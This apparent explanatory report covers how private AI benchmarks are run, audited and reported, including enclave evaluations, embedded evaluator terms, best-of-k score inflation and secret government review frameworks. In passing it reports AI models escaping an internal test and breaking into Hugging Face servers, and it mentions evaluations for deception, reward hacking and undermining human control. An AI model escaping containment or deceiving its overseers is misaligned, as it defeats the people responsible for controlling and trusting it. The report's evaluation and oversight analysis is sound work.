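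Both sides also need to know what software is running inside, because a program could copy the secret prompts and send them out. The chip therefore hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results, producing a report called an attestation. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to. The report also includes a fresh number from whoever is checking, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. Ideally the source code is public and anyone can rebuild it into an identical file. Otherwise a matching hash shows only that some fixed program is running, not what it does.

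Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers the prompts and the testing code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party asks for the attestation and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model or benchmark to practice with.
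5. Each party uploads its code and its secret material.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs only what both have approved.
7. The enclave sends the results to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

The code may contain trade secrets, so a party can black out parts of it before the other party reviews it. The enclave ensures that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out.

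The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) was the evaluator in the main test. It was founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before. This matters because an enclave can't undo an earlier leak. The prompts covered hazards such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and Gemini's responses, and its staff graded the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

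The paper doesn't report how many prompts AVERI used or how Gemini scored, possibly because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing results from anything except the official test. The pilot shows that the procedure can work with real secrets on both sides. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software coordinating the test, contrasts the pilot with a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial ran the old model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset, and both the model and the data were already public.

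An enclave mainly provides evidence to the two parties using it. AVERI gets evidence that Google didn't see its prompts, and Google gets evidence that AVERI didn't copy its weights. A buyer who wanted to check either claim would need the attestation and the approved code. Even then, the buyer couldn't tell whether the weights Google uploaded are the ones used in the product it sells. The enclave also doesn't prevent a developer from tuning its model to the benchmark through repeated attempts.

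It also doesn't show anything about coverage. Trask and colleagues say that AVERI used "a selection" of AILuminate prompts, but they don't say how the prompts were chosen or how many belonged to each hazard category.

### Where the seal depended on Google

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of its design in several ways. The most serious is that some of the code that runs Gemini uses Google's own functions instead of open-source ones, because replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or restrict all of it to the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. But the approved list exists to stop hidden code from leaking the prompts, so AVERI had to trust Google more than the design intends.

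Another weakness is the enclave's operating system. Its source code is open and outsiders have validated its build process, but no outsider can reproduce the finished files exactly, because the process uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation.

These weaknesses matter more because Google owned both the cloud and the model being tested. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude to break one. A cloud company normally has little to gain from reading its customers' test questions, but Google could have gained from reading these, and AVERI relied partly on Google's services for proof that it couldn't. There is no sign that Google tried to. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would give the evaluator a better guarantee, though Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines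 with Gemini's encrypted weights.

The name "double-blind" is also questionable. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who received the drug, which keeps the assessors' expectations from affecting their judgments. AVERI's graders presumably knew they were reading Gemini's responses. Trask and colleagues elsewhere use the term "mutual secrecy", which better describes what the pilot provided. A test blind in the medical sense would mix responses from several models and hide the models' names from the graders. This would help reduce the kind of grader bias that Bansal and Maini simulated, although a grader might still recognize a familiar style.

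The method would also have to scale up considerably to test the leading models. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone would need 13 of these chips, all working as one sealed system. The computing overhead is less than 5%. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

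### How an auditor could certify coverage

An auditor who can read the items could check coverage by comparing them with a written specification. Suppose the specification for a 1,000-item legal test says that 40% of the items concern contracts, 35% legal research and 25% court filings. The auditor draws 200 items at random, and two lawyers each classify all 200 without seeing the tester's labels or each other's. They find that 52% of the sample concerns contracts. If the specification were right, chance would typically move this figure by about 3.5 points, so a difference of 12 points is strong evidence that the specification is wrong.

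The auditor should also publish how often the lawyers agreed, because shares mean little if experts can't tell the categories apart. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading, though. If 90% of the items concern contracts and both lawyers assign labels at random in those proportions, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

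Suppose the lawyers agree on 85% of the sample, and each labels 52% of it contracts, 30% research and 18% filings. They would agree on about 39% by chance, so κ is about 0.75. That is fairly good, but the auditor should still describe the disagreements. They might all be about whether finding a date in a lease counts as contract work or research, which would matter to a buyer who cares about leases.

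This audit would be cheap, since each lawyer would need only about 33 hours to review 200 items at ten minutes each. The tester could commit to the test beforehand and use a lottery to choose the sample, so that the auditor knows the items came from the real test and the public knows that nobody handpicked them. The tester would have to show the auditor the sampled items but wouldn't have to publish them.

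Reading a sample can also reveal faulty items. If a third of FrontierMath's problems had fatal errors at launch, as the later review suggested, an auditor who drew 20 at random would have had about a 0.03% chance of drawing no faulty ones. Errors in research-level mathematics are hard to recognize, but even if the auditor's experts could spot only one fatal error in five, they would have found at least one about three times out of four.

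An audit of this kind certifies only that the test matches its specification. An auditor usually can't judge whether the specification matches anybody's work, but the law firm can, because it has its own timesheets.

No auditor appears to have published such a check for a private AI benchmark. OpenAI did invite outsiders to review some of its internal testing methods in 2025, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain its open-weight gpt-oss models to be dangerous in areas such as biology or hacking. Repeating the experiments would have taken more computing infrastructure than most outsiders have, so the reviewers spent several weeks examining records of the model's attempts and the details of the method. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and published which recommendations it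 had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The reviewers were assessing whether the method could find the worst case, not what a set of test items covers.

### The terms for METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began letting METR, the nonprofit that had studied maintainers' reviews of AI-written code, work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says that METR will publish its risk assessment results. According to the update, Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see the information and share their evidence and conclusions.

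Six METR employees work at Anthropic with company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide the access and computing.

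METR's earlier work shows how an auditor can use private evidence. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that were missing from the public version of the report, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see.

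In a later case, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but gave readers the wrong impression. An auditor with access to a private benchmark could similarly point out that a test described as "diverse legal work" consists almost entirely of contracts.

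### The terms for OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's older contracts gave outside testers much less freedom. Under the terms it published in November 2025, testers had to get written approval before publishing their work. In the fall of 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix any problems before assessors published them.

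On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control over them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms appear in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

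Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI starting in early December. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, including material withheld from the public. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent.

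METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions), including failures that the company's existing tests may have missed. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that many safety researchers say the program falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. The publication rules still improve on the 2025 contracts, because assessors can now tell readers that a redaction weakened their evidence, whereas a company that must approve every publication could block that statement.

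### Whether the access extends to internal benchmarks

Transluce's pilot comes closest to an audit of coverage. Transluce staff will review the "scope and quality" of internal tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They can read selected non-public tests and many transcripts from earlier runs, and try their own tests on the same models. If they found a kind of deception that OpenAI's tests had missed, that would be direct evidence of a gap in coverage.

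However, OpenAI decides which tests Transluce may see. Readers would learn little about the other tests from a good report on ten that OpenAI chose, just as they learn little about a hidden test from hand-picked examples. Transluce can ask for more, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It would be better still if OpenAI gave Transluce a complete list of its alignment tests, so that Transluce could choose tests at random and publish how many it left out.

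The other assessors may also see internal benchmarks, but judging them isn't their main task. Apollo will get evaluation results, and METR will get records of how models behaved during OpenAI's tests. METR's broad access at Anthropic would probably let it read the company's internal benchmarks, though its announced job is to assess risks. None of the four has announced that it will classify test items or publish what share of them belongs to each kind.

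All of this work is also about safety, not the coding, legal and office benchmarks that developers advertise when they launch a model. An auditor with access to a developer's offices wouldn't normally see tests that belong to somebody else, such as Scale's leaderboards or CAISI's PortBench. Those testers would have to invite an auditor themselves. They would have less reason than a developer to fear the published report, because publishing, for example, the share of a legal test that deals with contracts wouldn't reveal the questions or anything about how a model works.

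## Scores that are never published or are published selectively

The developer's announced score of 62% on the law firm's hidden legal test could be misleading even if an auditor has read every item and found nothing wrong. The developer may have tested a dozen versions of its model and announced only the best result.

Developers can withhold scores even on a benchmark that anyone can download, so withholding results is a separate problem from withholding test items. A developer can use an unpublished score to choose which version of a model to release, or to decide that a model is too dangerous to release. Outsiders don't see that score, and they may also misread the published ones, because a score of 62% means something different if it is the best of 27 attempts.

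### How much the best score overstates

Suppose a developer tests k equally good versions of a model. Each score is the true success rate plus a chance error, with standard error σ. If the errors follow a bell curve and any two of them have correlation ρ, then

expected best score = true rate + mₖ σ √(1 − ρ)

where mₖ is the average value of the highest of k independent draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. With independent errors, the best of 27 scores is therefore expected to be two standard errors too high. On a 200-item test that is about seven points, so a published 62% could easily come from 27 versions that all deserve 55%.

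Versions of one model usually answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right, so their errors aren't independent. Shared luck raises or lowers all their scores together, so it doesn't add to the inflation from choosing the highest score. The table shows the expected inflation, in percentage points, on a 200-item test when the true rate is near 50%.

| Versions tested | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.46 | Correlation of 0.92 |
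|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 |

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured both correlations in the same family of small models, using the average of GSM8K and MMLU as the score. When they treated the individual questions as the random sample, the correlation was 0.46, mainly because GSM8K has far fewer questions and so contributed 91% of the chance variation. The correlation was 0.92 when they instead treated MMLU's subjects as the random sample. The right correction therefore depends on what the items are supposed to be a sample of, even for someone who has all the data.

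Outsiders usually know neither the number of versions nor the correlation, so Yang and Chen calculated how many versions a developer could have secretly tested before a published lead lost its statistical support. They did this for 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be convincing even if its developer had tested only one version. One of the other three leads would lose its support if the developer had secretly tested as few as three versions. Hidden selection therefore hardly matters for most of these pairs, because their order was already uncertain.

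Real versions also differ in quality, so the one with the best score tends to be better than average. If the versions' true rates have a standard deviation of τ and the errors are independent, the best score is expected to be mₖ√(τ² + σ²) above the average true rate. A share τ² / (τ² + σ²) of this gain is real improvement and the rest is luck, so half of it is real when τ and σ are equal.

A developer can also choose which benchmark scores to publish. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of five points on each test. Each model will score higher on about ten tests, by an average of four points. Either developer could make its model appear better by publishing accurate scores from only the tests its model won.

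Readers could treat the ten missing scores as probably bad only if they knew the developer had run those tests. A developer could solve this problem by publishing a list of tests before running them and then reporting every result, much as CAISI committed to its benchmarks before evaluating DeepSeek V4.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025 to identify the companies behind unreleased models.

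The researchers found 27 private models from Meta, all in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision models, for a total of 43. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which develops competing models, and they disclose this in the paper.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private models' scores, so they don't know how much selection raised Llama 4's rating. They simulated the possible effect but reported conflicting results. In a summary, they write that testing ten variants adds about 100 points to the best rating, but in the main text they write that testing 20 adds about 50. By the formula above, the observed ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first result and about 27 to produce the second.

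In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. That is a good reason to reject 100 points as an estimate of what happened on the site, but it doesn't change the direction of the effect. LMArena accepts that direction but argues that the effect is small.

Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site, submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organizers. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap. They do, and chance easily explains the gap, but a developer who can publish the higher rating benefits from this kind of chance. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 38 points apart,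 with nine models in between. That gap probably includes some real difference in quality.

LMArena estimates that testing 50 models would raise the best rating by about 11 points after 3,000 votes. This seems reasonable. If 50 equal models each receive 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known, each rating has a standard error of about six points, and the highest would be about 14 points too high on average. After 1,000 votes each, it would be about 25 points too high.

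The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an undisclosed policy that benefited a few companies. LMArena says that it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. But it also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules weren't clear about this.

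Under a policy LMArena adopted in May 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, the site would mark the released model's rating "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026 the site, now called Arena, had broadened the rule. It marks the rating of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes come in. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it won't stop the test, and it will publish the score.

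Fresh votes are a good remedy for luck because a model's luck in March doesn't carry over to April. The inflation would disappear if the site discarded the old votes, but if it pooled 1,000 old votes with 2,000 fresh ones, about a third would remain, or seven points for the best of 27 independent variants. Arena's policy doesn't specify whether old votes are discarded or pooled. A fixed hidden test would need new items to correct for luck in this way.

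Arena still sends the results of anonymous tests privately to the developer, who can withdraw a model partway through. It sets no fixed limit on how many variants a developer can test. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, perhaps three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. Publishing only the number of variants tested would be a smaller change, but it would let readers roughly correct for selective publication.

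Private tests also give developers prompts they can use for training. Cohere's share of the site's prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, so the gain on the live site could be quite different.

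### Internal tests in system cards

Developers often release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Many of the tests in these reports are internal, so the developer writes the items, runs the model and decides which results to include.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, included a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A. It consisted of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. The model had to diagnose each problem from the relevant code and records, and only its first attempt counted. OpenAI could hardly publish the test itself, but this description gives readers useful information about it, including its limits. Each problem was worth five percentage points, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 points. The problems were also unusually hard to solve, so they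 couldn't represent routine research.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gave results from an internal test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. By publishing a score for a model that nobody outside can use, Anthropic disclosed something about what it has in reserve. But the significance of Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview depends on the number of tasks. The lead would be only slightly larger than its standard error with 100 pass-or-fail tasks, but more than three times its standard error with 1,000.

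The published version of Anthropic's February risk report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. METR was still concerned that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal suites of AI research tests.

Readers also need to know what a reported success involved. The system card for Mythos Preview reports that the model was the first to complete one of a set of private "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for a model to attack. *How good is Mythos?* quotes two details from the card that help readers judge how realistic the test is: the networks' weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, and an estimate that one simulated attack would take an expert more than ten hours. The article also explains that, on a 32-step range used by UK AISI, completion meant finishing every step in at least one of ten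 attempts. A model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of meeting that standard, so readers need the number of successes.

Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into one index, based on a public index from Epoch AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Judging by Anthropic's chart, Mythos Preview scored about eight points above Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. At the previous trend, which Anthropic put at 15.7 points a year, eight points would be about six months of progress.

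When Anthropic later added Claude Opus 4.7, it gave the earlier trend as about 13.6 points a year, according to a passage quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. At that rate, the same eight points would be seven months of progress. The two calculations may have used different models or a different mix of benchmarks, which anyone with the scores behind the index could check.

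One added sentence can sometimes resolve such a doubt. In late 2025, Anthropic amended a system card to clarify that certain scores came from a semi-private set and that it hadn't trained on that set.

### Tests with dangerous content

Some tests would be dangerous to publish even if contamination weren't a problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by AI developers, describes one way to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. The instructions and answer key for such a test could help a real attacker.

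Most of what readers need is much less sensitive. Suppose 40 novices work without the model and 20% succeed, while 35% of another 40 succeed with it. The difference is 15 points, but its standard error is almost 10 points, so the model might have no effect or might raise the success rate by more than 30 points. Readers can't see this uncertainty if a report says only that the model gave "limited" help. The report could show it by giving the group sizes and success rates, without describing any laboratory steps.

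STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this approach to chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a particular threat, how they built and graded it, and how hard they tried to get the model's best performance. They also report the results, a comparison with human performance, and the reasoning that led from the results to a judgment about risk. In Truong and colleagues' terms, much of this is benchmark design rather than content, so developers can usually disclose it safely.

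Comparing a model's score with people's scores is especially useful when the test questions are secret. A score of 60% on secret biology questions means little by itself, but readers can interpret it if they know that specialists scored 40% with the same time and tools. However, even a very good description of one test doesn't show whether the developer left other tests out of its report. To find omissions, somebody needs a list of all the tests the developer ran.

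### The unpublished US framework

The US executive order of June 2026 called for classified hacking tests, which outsiders never expected to read. But the administration has also withheld the voluntary framework that governs how developers submit models. Under the order, a developer can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before anyone else, and let selected "trusted partners" use it early.

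The rest of what outsiders know comes mostly from press reports. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with a briefing said that neither condition was clearly defined. Companies were reportedly told to submit models that were almost ready for launch. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether developers could also share their models with foreign governments. The answer could affect independent checks by bodies such as UK AISI.

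Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework and related records on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Marcus (2026) showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government first released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out.

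Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the October 30 letter containing the refusal that The Information reported. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. They include the seven-page framework, a draft executive order and 28 messages naming trusted partners. The government withheld the framework by citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privileges that protect internal advice. For the messages, it also cited confidential business information, because the names came from companies' customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

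The national security argument is hard to reconcile with what an official told reporters in August. According to the complaint, the official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said the administration still wouldn't broadcast it to everyone. The exemption the government later cited covers only classified information. The framework's status may have changed, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

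Officials have also defended the secrecy by saying the document is still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). This is a weak reason because agencies regularly publish drafts, as NIST did with its guide to benchmark testing. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding how the program works. That distinction seems right, since publishing the test items could show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about, and publishing the threshold would give developers a target to stay just below. Publishing the rules about who reviews a model and how often a developer may submit one would be much less risky.

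A list of the broad types of behavior tested would probably be safe to publish too. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy complains that outside researchers working on this kind of failure can't tell whether the government's review checks for it.

The rule on repeated submissions matters because a developer may want a low score here. A model that stays below the threshold avoids the special treatment, so the developer would gain by submitting several versions and releasing the one that scored worst. Suppose the test has 200 pass-or-fail items, the threshold is 50% and every version has a true rate of 55%. A single version would fall below the threshold about 8% of the time, but at least one of 27 would do so about 89% of the time if their errors were independent. The government could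 prevent this by counting every attempt, and it could announce that rule without revealing anything about the test.
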